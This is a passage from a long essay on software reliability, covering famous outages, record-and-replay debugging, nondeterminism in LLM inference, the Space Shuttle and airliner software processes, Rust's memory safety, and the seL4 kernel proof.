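Source access helps people predict failures in error handling, because an engineer can search the code for every place where it handles an error and test each one. (A neural network's weights have no such labelled places.) Two of the four cases above were failures of this kind. The Ariane unit stopped when it detected a number that was too large, and Cloudflare's software stopped when it detected a file that was too large. If someone at Cloudflare had given the program a file with 201 features, they would have seen it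 crash.

### Explaining failures and predicting them

The engineers in all four cases found the technical cause, most of them within hours:

| | Time to find the cause | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Official report after 45 days | The rocket was lost |
| CrowdStrike | Less than a day | 10 days until about 99% of computers were back online |
| Cloudflare | About 2 hours | 3 hours for most traffic |
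| AWS | 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS | 14.5 hours |

They had the same code the day before the failure but, like Bentley and his students, had no failing input to examine. After the failure they had one, such as a flight path or a file. To find the fault beforehand, an engineer would also have needed to know something that was not written next to the faulty line, such as how fast the new rocket would accelerate or what another team was about to do to a database.

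People could have predicted these failures. The Ariane engineers worried about the right problem but reached the wrong answer about one variable. They had the access they needed to find the mistake by rerunning the software with the predicted flight path, but someone still had to decide to run that test.

Case reports also give a biased picture of how often inspection works. AWS promises a public report only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, so faults that reviewers catch early don't appear. Lions and the other board members noted that reviewers on a programme as large as Ariane 5 deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures. We therefore cannot use four famous failures to estimate what share of faults engineers catch in advance.

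Hindsight makes the missed clues look more obvious than they were. Comparing 20 with 21 is easy once you know which two numbers to compare, but CrowdStrike's software must contain many pairs of numbers that ought to match. Yuan and colleagues also worked backwards from known failures, but their random sample is a better guide than a few famous disasters, and a team can follow the rule of testing every error handler without hindsight.

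Companies that investigate their own outages also choose what to report. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that the AWS summary did not explain why the outage took so long to resolve. The technical sequence is probably reliable, because engineers inside and outside the company would notice a serious mistake in it. Explanations of why nobody noticed the problem earlier are harder to check. To measure how well engineers predict failures, researchers would need to record engineers' predictions before a system went into use, then count the predicted failures that happened, the predicted failures that didn't, and the failures the engineers missed.

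## Replay in practice: what exact reruns do for debugging and testing

The Ariane investigators could reproduce the rocket's failure by supplying the same flight path. The AWS race condition would have been much harder to reproduce because it depended on an unusual delay.

### Why the same input can lead to different runs

Many programs divide their work among *threads*, which run at the same time and share memory. Suppose two threads each add one to a counter that starts at 5. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read the counter before either has written its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The outcome may depend on a timing difference of less than a millionth of a second.

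A program can behave differently from one run to the next even if its user types exactly the same thing. Network messages may arrive late or out of order, and the clock gives a new reading on every run. Some processor instructions return random numbers, and another returns the number of the processor core running the program, which may change during the run.

Programmers call a fault that disappears when they try to examine it a *Heisenbug*, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For example, the delay from printing a value may stop two threads from colliding. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, contrasted Heisenbugs with *Bohrbugs*, which cause the same failure every time. He conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing has already removed most of the Bohrbugs.

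Jim Gray's figures came from the software that managed print queues on several dozen systems made by his employer, Tandem Computers. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. The retry failed in only one of 132 cases. This is a small sample from one program, and the log may include some defects several times, but the result fits what systems programmers had told each other for years.

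Tandem's customers benefited because a retry under slightly different conditions usually succeeded. Gray warned that two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep would both fail on any programming fault, as Ariane's two units later did. An inexact rerun is therefore often better for keeping a service going, but a programmer looking for the cause of a failure wants an exact one.

### Recording a run

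A debugging tool called rr, which began at Mozilla, can repeat such a run exactly. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that processors are mostly deterministic. If rr saves everything that reaches the program from outside, and when it arrives, the processor can recompute the rest.

1. rr runs only one of the program's threads at a time and records when it switches between them.
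2. When the program asks the operating system for something, such as part of a file or a network message, rr saves the answer.
3. Some events interrupt the program, and rr has to record exactly where. It notes how many conditional branches (choices between two paths) the program has executed so far, along with the values in the processor's registers.
4. During replay, rr runs the program's own instructions again. It supplies the saved answers without opening the files or contacting the network, and interrupts the program at the same points.

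A programmer can stop the replay anywhere and look at values that nobody thought to log. She can also work backwards from a wrong value to the instruction that wrote it. Inspecting the replay doesn't make a Heisenbug disappear, because the recording has already fixed the order of events.

O'Callahan and colleagues measured how long several tasks took, compared with a normal run:

| Task | Recording | Replay |
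|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 times as long | 0.72 |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| A network test of Samba, a file-sharing program | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| A JavaScript speed test | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Building a program, with up to eight jobs at once | 7.85 | 11.93 |

Replaying the file copy was faster than the original because the operating system had less to do. The build slowed down partly because rr allows only one thread to run at a time. Restricting the build to a single core, without rr, made it take 3.4 times as long.

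Running one thread at a time also hides some faults. When threads run on several cores at once, one core's changes to memory may reach another in an unexpected order, and rr cannot reproduce failures that depend on this. Other races may not happen while rr is recording, so its developers added a "chaos mode" that switches between threads more randomly.

*OmniLink* (2026) tests multithreaded programs by randomising their behaviour, and records each run with rr in case it fails. With these recordings, its developers could replay failures in all the systems they evaluated, except failures caused by the order in which cores see changes to memory.

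Replay also helps with tests that pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. Developers are tempted to ignore such tests. O'Callahan and colleagues put a lot of effort into the ones in rr's own test suite and found that the test itself was usually at fault, but sometimes the cause was a real bug in rr or the Linux kernel. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) addresses the same problem in Servo, a browser engine. According to the paper, rr could in principle solve the problem, but its recordings are large and it handles parallel work slowly, so the paper proposes recording only the scheduling of threads and the messages between them.

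### A race that happens once in a million runs

Qu suggested that some race conditions go wrong only about once in a million runs. With such a race, the chance of seeing at least one failure in three million runs is

**1 − (1 − 0.000001)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95**

which is the 3/*n* rule for clean tests turned round. If each run takes a second, three million runs take about 35 days on one machine. The programmer has to record all of them, since she can't know in advance which one will fail. If recording makes each run take 1.5 times as long, she needs 52 days, or about half a day on 100 machines. (This assumes that recording doesn't change how often the race occurs.) She can delete the recordings of successful runs. Once she has a recording of the failure, a single replay will show it to her again.

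Replay therefore doesn't help her catch the first failure, but it saves her almost all the work of reproducing it. It can't confirm that her repair works, because the repaired program may execute a different number of branches, and the recording fits only the program that made it. To show by testing alone that the failure now occurs in fewer than one in a million runs, she would need another three million runs without a failure. She would probably rely instead on her understanding of the cause, which she got from the replay.

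### A simulated cluster

Engineers can also make rare events common, and repeatable from the start. The developers of FoundationDB, a database that spreads its data over a cluster of machines, test it by *deterministic simulation*. They run the database software for the whole cluster inside a single process, with a simulated network, disks and clock. A random number generator decides which messages arrive late and which machines crash. The generator starts from a seed, so running the same code with the same seed reproduces the whole run, including the failures.

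The simulated clock can jump straight to the next event, so an hour's wait for a reply takes almost no real time. According to *FoundationDB*, an entry in the online Encyclopedia of Database Systems, the simulated problems include network failures, changes to the database's configuration and mistakes by administrators.

A simulator like this might have exposed the AWS race. Suppose the long delay behind it occurs once in a million updates. Engineers would have to run about three million updates for a 95% chance of seeing the delay. If the simulator imposed a long delay on one update in 100, about 300 updates would give the same chance of exposing the race, provided nothing else about the race was rare. But the tests would no longer follow the operational profile, so engineers could not use the results directly to estimate how often the real system fails.

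The evidence that this works well comes mostly from people with an interest in the product. FoundationDB's developers say that simulation has made the database extremely stable and lets them release new features quickly. *FoundationDB* (2022), a blog summary of their 2021 paper, quotes their statement that Apple, Snowflake and other companies rely on the database because of its consistency, robustness and availability. The encyclopedia entry adds that Jepsen, a project known for finding faults in databases, didn't need to test this one, but gives no source. Large companies would probably not keep important data in a database that often lost it, so their use of FoundationDB is some evidence that it is reliable. It doesn't show how much of that reliability is due to simulation, since the developers may just be unusually careful.

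Simulation also has the weakness that the Ariane engineers ran into when they replaced the real measuring units with software stand-ins. The simulator runs the real database code but imitates the disks and the network. If a real disk fails in a way the developers never thought to imitate, no seed will produce that failure.

### Why a chatbot gives different answers to the same prompt

If a developer sets a chatbot's *temperature* to zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of picking one at random. Its answers to the same prompt still vary, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why.

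Because of rounding, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1238 to 1240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

The order of the additions can vary with the number of requests a server is handling. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions in a way that is fast for a batch of that size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though nobody else's text enters the calculation. Many engineers thought the order varied because the cores of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that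 a graphics chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication, and that the operations used to run a language model generally behave this way.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, until the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. After the researchers rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

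The fix made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Later researchers have tried to reduce this slowdown. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. In another test, 11 requests ran together and only one needed a reproducible answer, but the whole batch slowed by 56%. Their alternative generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If the two versions disagree, it goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. With this method, the same 11 requests ran within 3% of full speed.

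Other groups keep the batch shape fixed. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding, after finding that one matrix multiplication ran up to 36 times slower with the order-preserving method. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for the runs a researcher wants to compare, and uses standard software for the calculations. *Vosti* (2026) formally proves that an implementation is deterministic under stated assumptions, and notes that several production systems now have modes for reproducible output.

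*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem, and the evidence supports this when the hardware and software stay the same. Reproducing results on different machines is harder. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers, especially when the model reasons at length first. Someone who wants to replay a chatbot's answer a year later may need the same chips and software as well as the prompt and seed. Interpretability researchers have an easier time because they can usually run a model alone on their own machine with a fixed batch size.

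### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- A routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change to the way the company shared out traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
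- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer.
- A latent fault in a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, affected a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

The compiler fault was particularly hard to reproduce. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked it until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the original problem. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, as with the bugs Gray called Heisenbugs.

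Anthropic's engineers had the weights and their own source code, but they often lacked an example of the failure. Privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. The company's standard evaluations also didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that triggered the compiler fault, which the compiler's developers could use to investigate it. They suspected the fault had also occurred on Sonnet 4 but never reproduced it there, and they reversed the change on that model as a precaution.

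This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check its statement that it never reduces quality to cope with high demand. Its admission that its engineers failed to reproduce a fault is easier to believe, because it doesn't make the company look good.

Recording every run in full would have helped, but it would have meant saving users' conversations along with details of the batches and chips that processed them. For a service with millions of users, that would have been expensive and would have conflicted with the privacy rules.

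### Using exact reruns to test a change

If reruns are exact, a researcher can change one thing and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. She might remove a sentence from a prompt or switch off one of the network's neurons. Without exact reruns, she would have to run each version many times and compare the averages.

In the Feynman test, rounding alone changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City". If she switched off a neuron and saw the same substitution, she could conclude that switching it off caused the new wording, but not that the neuron had anything to do with geography, because many other small disturbances might have had the same effect. To find out whether it did, she would have to try other prompts and other neurons.

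Saved failures also make good *regression tests*, which engineers rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not come back. The test for Bloch's binary search needs only a long list and a suitable target, and anyone can tell whether the new version crashes. A saved prompt is harder to use as a test because a retrained chatbot will probably word its answer differently, so somebody has to judge whether the new answer is acceptable. Training the model on the saved prompts may also correct its answers to them but not to similar questions.

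Engineers learn little about untried inputs by rerunning old cases. They can learn more from simulation, because each new seed can produce a run nobody has seen. But those runs contain only the kinds of events the simulation's developers chose to include. A chatbot's developers can similarly generate new prompts, though they have to decide what to ask.

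## Track records: processes and languages that lowered failure rates

Some teams have run software for decades with very few serious failures. The engineers at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could also read and rerun their programs, so something else must explain these teams' lower failure rates. The best-documented examples come from the Space Shuttle, airliners and Google's Android phones.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

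The Shuttle's main flight program throttled the engines, steered the vehicle and guided it to landing. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the program had about 420,000 lines of code, another 1.4 million lines were used to build and test it, and about 275 people supported all of this software. Four computers ran identical copies of the program and compared results every few milliseconds. A fifth held a separate backup program, which no crew had needed by 1996.

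IBM wrote the main program for NASA, which set the requirements and controlled changes through a formal board. Developers inspected designs and code at every step. Another company, Intermetrics, looked for errors independently. NASA then spent six to nine months testing each release and training crews on it before it flew.

The team also kept a record of every known fault, including how long it had existed and why nobody had detected it sooner. Whenever someone found a fault, the team had to:

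1. remove it,
2. identify its root cause,
3. repair the step in the process that should have caught it, and
4. search the rest of the program for similar faults.

IBM's own figures showed that its checks caught 98% of errors before the first release of each version. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) counts the serious ones that got through in the first 12 years of flight:

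| Errors in the main program | Number |
|---|---|
| Could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed the crew, in released versions | 16 |
| The same, in versions that flew | 8 (9 in another passage) |
| The same, encountered in flight | 0 |
| Less severe errors encountered in flight | 12, of which 3 threatened the mission |

This is an excellent record, but admirers have exaggerated it. A 1984 interview with IBM's engineers, Spector and Gifford's *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, described IBM's job as supplying "error-free" software. A much-quoted 1996 magazine article, *They Write the Right Stuff*, called the program bug-free and perfect, yet reported 17 errors in its last 11 versions in the same paragraph. Orr, who had tested the software himself, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that it still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors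 when the Challenger was lost in January 1986, an accident that software did not cause.

### Faults that the Shuttle team found late

Orr lists seven errors that flew and could have killed a crew. (The council says another error flew that Orr classes as never flown, which may explain part of the difference between their counts.) Four of the seven were on board for the first mission in 1981. Five were found only in the 32 months after Challenger, when the Shuttle was grounded and the teams searched the software again. He lists none found after flights resumed in 1988, although the Shuttle flew for another 23 years.

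One of these errors shows how the four-step procedure worked, and another shows how it could fail. In September 1981 the crew of the second mission were in a simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain after losing all three engines. All four main computers froze at once, and the backup took over. The main computers had started a routine a second time before its first run finished, which could happen only if the program detected the third engine failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. The routine then used an invalid number to choose its next instruction and jumped to an unrelated part of the program.

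IBM then audited the program for other routines that could go wrong if something changed before they finished. The audit missed a second such error, in the code that supplied fuel to the Shuttle's steering jets during an emergency. Orr thinks the auditor examined the relevant variable but explained it away because the requirements for switching between types of emergency were confusing. The error remained in the software for at least 24 missions before a code review for an unrelated change exposed it in 1986. If the error had been triggered, the backup program could not have saved the crew, because the jets would have had no fuel.

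The auditors had the source code, knew exactly what kind of fault they were looking for and had a strong reason to find it, but they still missed one. As with the overflow on Ariane 5, somebody apparently considered whether the fault could occur and wrongly ruled it out.

A more mundane error came in 1982, when a programmer turned a fixed limit of 0.05 g into an adjustable setting and a missed unit conversion made it 1.61 g. The team had inspected this very simple change but not tested it. Crew training exposed the mistake before the software flew. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes a problem before the first launch. About 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, the backup program would not start alongside the main one, and the Shuttle flew two days later.

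The best-known failure in flight came in May 1992, when the crew of Endeavour were trying to reach a stranded satellite. The program that planned the approach failed to converge on a solution because it compared very precise numbers with less precise limits. Engineers on the ground sent up a suitable value and saved the mission. An IBM manager said, correctly, that the company had coded the software properly and that it had passed all its tests. The mismatched precision was in the requirements.

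Intermetrics had already built a tool to look for such mismatches and found more than 3,400 places where they might occur. To save money, the programme then limited detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which excluded this one. The National Research Council thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if the work had continued.

### How much credit the Shuttle process deserves

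The whole software effort cost about $100 million a year in the early 1990s. That is nearly $240 a year for each line of the main flight program, though the money paid for more than that program.

Orr reports NASA's estimates of the risk from software errors during ascent. For the first flight, NASA's risk analysts put the chance that an error would destroy the vehicle and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew at 1 in 600. Near the end of the programme, when there were no ejection seats, they put the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400. Their estimate of the total risk of losing the Shuttle fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software made up about 2% of the risk at both times. But these figures came from analysis, and the flights alone could not confirm them. By the 3/*n* rule, 135 missions without a loss due to software support only a claim that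 software causes less than about one loss in 45 flights.

Some of the improvement would probably have happened under a less careful process too. The same program stayed in use for 30 years, and each release changed only part of it, so old faults gradually disappeared. Astronauts spent many hours in simulators, where they found errors that the programmers' tests had missed. An experienced team also helped, and NASA's retrospective, *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, names morale and an unstable workforce as problems, especially between 1993 and 1998. Nobody wrote a second Shuttle program using ordinary methods, so we can't measure how much the process contributed.

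The council also found that inspectors mostly checked that the code matched the requirements and rarely asked whether the requirements were right. They paid little attention to rare combinations of problems, such as a crew mistake during a hardware failure. A study for NASA estimated that handling rare conditions better could have prevented more than half of the failures seen late in testing, and more than two-thirds of the most serious ones.

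### Airliners and the rule for testing decisions

Most airliner software follows DO-178B, a standard from 1992, or its successor, DO-178C. Both classify software by the worst effect a failure could have and are strictest where a failure could cause a crash.

Developers have to *trace* each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. If a requirement has no code, something is missing. Somebody has to justify or remove any code that has no requirement. Tracing gives reviewers a systematic way to notice omissions, which testers in Basili and Selby's experiment often missed, but it works only for requirements that somebody wrote down.

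For the most critical software, the standard also requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. Testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Imagine a simple rule that allows reverse thrust, which helps an aircraft brake on the runway, only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the left or the right wheels are turning. Four tests are enough:

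| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | blocked |
| 3 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, so they show that the lever matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 do it for the right wheels. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the two sets of wheels, test 1 would fail. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests of this kind, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

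In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson called the rule extremely costly and wrote that studies had yet to substantiate its benefits. Those benefits would be hard to demonstrate from accidents, because accidents are rare and all software in the strictest category has to follow the rule. Developers also do the tracing, reviews and testing together, so we cannot tell from the record which of them helped.

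Jackson also describes an accident in which the software behaved as it does in test 3. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain and slid along the water on the runway. Its wheels did not turn, so the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end. Jackson notes that his account is simplified. The designers wanted to prevent reverse thrust in the air, and they had treated turning wheels as equivalent to being on the ground, so a tester who ran test 3 would have marked it as a pass.

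### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes do not count against the DO-178 record that Daniels and Tudor cited, because the software met its requirements.

Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which tilted the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

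Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation of the software. The code matched its requirements, so replaying it exactly with the faulty sensor data would have reproduced the dive without revealing a coding error. To object, a reviewer would have had to ask what would happen if the one sensor the software relied on failed, and to doubt the assumption about pilots. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed the nose too high.

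Good software is only one reason flying is safe. Airlines have trained pilots and duplicate equipment, and public investigators study each serious accident so manufacturers can correct the cause. These measures probably prevent some software faults from causing crashes.

### Languages that rule out one kind of fault

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a list or keep using memory after giving it up. *Memory safety* is a guarantee that neither can happen. Java provides it partly by checking every list position while the program runs, which is why Bloch's binary search crashed instead of reading memory outside the list.

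Rust, a newer language, checks much of a program's memory use before the program runs. Each piece of memory has one owner, and other parts of the program may only borrow it. The compiler rejects a program if a borrower could still use the memory after its owner releases it. Like Java, Rust checks list positions while the program runs. In ordinary Rust code, the FFmpeg fault would probably have crashed the program instead of writing to the wrong memory.

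Programmers benefit from this without having to foresee any particular failure. They also don't need a specification of the whole program, since the same rule works for both a video player and a web browser.

Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages several years ago. The security company ThreatDown, citing Google's figures, reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The drop in the number of vulnerabilities is better evidence than the drop in share, because a share can fall when other kinds of vulnerability become more common.

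The vulnerabilities declined while the amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing, so Google did not achieve this by rewriting its old code. Google (2024) explained that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code and that their number decays exponentially as code ages. If old vulnerabilities last four years on average and programmers add no new ones, just under half remain after three years (e^(−3/4), or 47%). Age therefore explains much of the fall, but old code was also ageing before Google adopted Rust. The most likely explanation is that programmers were no longer replacing old faults with new ones as quickly. Fuzzing and other defences may also have helped.

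### Comparing Rust with C and C++

Vander Stoep reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines.

One fault is a small sample, and the Rust code is young, so other faults may still be hidden. With one fault found, the 95% upper limit on the density is about one per million lines. If the Rust code is two years old on average and its faults take an average of four years to find, people would have found only about 39% of them. Allowing for both, the true density could be as high as about 2.4 per million lines, still about 400 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The comparison may be biased because programmers used Rust for different kinds of work or because Google has an interest in its success, but the bias would have to be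 very large to explain this gap.

The guarantee has an exception. Programmers sometimes have to do things that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling code written in C. They put these operations in blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of Android's Rust code. If a line in these blocks were as dangerous as a line of C, the 200,000 or so unsafe lines should have contained about 200 vulnerabilities. Google had found one, and it had caught that one before release. (Carlini and colleagues also found a memory fault in a program written in a memory-safe language.)

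The number may be low partly because reviewers know where to look. To rule out memory faults, a C programmer has to check every line, while a Rust programmer can concentrate on the blocks marked `unsafe` and check that the rest of the program can use each one safely. Reading the source is much more useful when the language limits where a given fault can occur.

Rust also seems to add little work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size, and many programmers worked in both languages. But Google did not assign the work at random, so easier projects or keener programmers could explain some of the difference.

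Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of fault. A program that lets an employee buy minus five days of holiday can be written in any language. Cloudflare's newer program was written in Rust and still crashed when its file grew too big.

### How little evidence there was in 2007

These three records may be the best available, but we can learn little from them about practices in general. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded that a better process can lead to better software, but that the connection is too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable. Even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

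The council's 1996 case study had been more hopeful, arguing that the Shuttle team could show statistically that following its process would produce software of known quality. The two views are compatible because the Shuttle team had a history that a company writing a new program for a new purpose lacks. The team revised one program for decades, so the errors in earlier releases were a reasonable guide to the next.

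Jackson, who drew heavily on the 2007 study, compared software with cars. US authorities at the time kept records of every fatal road accident, about 40,000 a year, and researchers could use them to identify dangerous designs. No agency kept similar records for software, and many companies would not even reveal how many defects a repair had fixed.

The council therefore wanted developers to state exactly which properties a system has and under what conditions, and to support that claim with evidence instead of relying on a good process as proof. An outsider should be able to check the evidence for at most a tenth of what it cost to produce. The council warned that this might be too expensive for some systems, and that people might then have to accept simpler ones or do without.

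Researchers have collected far more data since then. Studies by Qu and by Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the lifetimes of many thousands of faults, and Google published its comparison of languages. But most of this data concerns vulnerabilities and open-source code. Unlike road accident records, it rarely lets researchers link a practice to the harm users suffer.

### Would better software follow if buyers paid for it?

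Some people would instead conclude that most software is unreliable because hardly anyone pays for reliability. Its record would then be evidence of its makers' incentives, and very little evidence of the limits of reading or testing code.

The council noted that Apple and Adobe sold software "as is", and Microsoft promised only that its product would work substantially as described for 90 days. If buyers can't tell good software from bad, a company gains little by spending more on quality, and few companies would pay what the Shuttle's software cost per line.

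But money was sometimes short even on the Shuttle. Before the first flight, Orr had to run an 18-hour test on a computer that he could use for only three hours each weekend, so it took him six or seven weeks. NASA later planned to drop the independent checks to save $3.2 million a year, about 3% of the software budget, but gave up the plan when the council objected. With a larger budget, NASA might also have found the Endeavour error.

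Other faults are harder to blame on a lack of money. The auditor who dismissed the fuel fault had time to consider it. The crew found the timing error by practising an unusual emergency. A bigger budget would have paid for more practice, but the crew still would not have known which half-second mattered. Incentives probably explain why most software is much worse than the Shuttle's, but the Shuttle's software had faults despite generous funding.

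Like the argument about a better reader, the objection also concedes that access is not enough by itself.

### What the successes had in common

The Shuttle and airliner programs did limited jobs for customers who could say in detail what they wanted. The Shuttle's requirements kept changing as NASA added landing sites and altered the engine controls, although stable requirements are often said to be essential. The team followed a strict process for deciding on each change and recording which lines of code it affected. A company that changes its product every week could copy the record-keeping, but would find it much harder to copy the months of testing before each release.

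The role of simplicity is harder to judge, because the Shuttle's four computers checked one another hundreds of times a second, which is not a simple design. But the Shuttle's late faults suggest why simplicity matters. Most involved emergencies, precise timing or the connections between computers, where one event could interrupt another in many different ways. Jackson thinks that keeping a design simple and its parts separate may do more than anything else to make a system's critical properties easier to establish.

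Android is the exception because Google sharply reduced one class of fault across a huge, constantly changing system that does thousands of jobs. Rust's designers tried to prevent a particular kind of error in every program written in the language, whereas the Shuttle team tried to get everything right in a single program.

The Shuttle team's habit of searching for similar faults after each error may be the easiest practice for others to adopt. Engineers must be able to recognise a similar fault, which they can do when the cause is a routine that starts twice or a number with the wrong precision. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, its developers can test similar prompts, but they usually don't know which other prompts would trigger the same fault in the weights.

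## Formal verification: what proofs have excluded and what got through

Rust's compiler rejects a program unless it can establish that no part of the program will use memory after its owner has released it. *Formal verification* extends this kind of check to any property that people can state precisely. Someone writes a specification in mathematical notation, a person or a program looks for a proof that the code or design meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

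### Proving that a program sorts a list

Testing a sorting program on one list shows only whether it sorts that list correctly. A short proof can cover all of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, and longer lists too. For example, a program could sort a list by setting aside the first item, sorting the rest in the same way, and then inserting the set-aside item before the first one that is at least as large.

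1. An empty list is already sorted, so the program is right for lists of length zero.
2. Suppose the program is right for every list of *n* items. Given *n* + 1 items, it sorts the last *n* correctly. Inserting the remaining item in its place keeps the list in order and loses nothing.
3. The program is therefore right for one item, so it is right for two, and so on for any length.

A proof that a program is right is only as good as the definition of "right". If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also say that the output has the same items as the input. Even then, a program that turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 might pass, unless the specification says that each item must appear equally often in both. It should also require the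 program to finish, since a program that runs forever never gives a wrong answer.

Bentley's proof of binary search failed in another way, because it assumed unbounded integers and his readers' computers used 32-bit integers. A proof checker with an accurate model of 32-bit arithmetic would have rejected his proof that `middle` lies between `left` and `right` unless he limited the length of the list. A checker that modeled integers as unbounded would have accepted the proof.

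### seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a very small kernel that leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel matches its specification.

The team wrote about the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, a second specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code itself. The team proved that the C code does only what the second specification allows, and that the second specification allows only what the abstract one allows. Their model let programs running on the kernel do anything, including attack it. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop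 or overflow its memory.

The effort in person-years (one person's work for a year) was:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code covered. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six person-years, now that the tools existed.

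Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. This comparison slightly understates what testing can find, because few people had used the kernel by then. But the faults were often simple, such as typing errors and missed updates, and many could crash the kernel or create a vulnerability. One involved a marker value, like the faults in FFmpeg and in Basili and Selby's database program. The hardware returned 255 to mean "no interrupt is waiting", but one place in the code checked for zero.

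The proof left several things as assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current ones. They include:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) in the ARM version, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up;
- hardware that behaves as the model predicts, and correct management of its caches;
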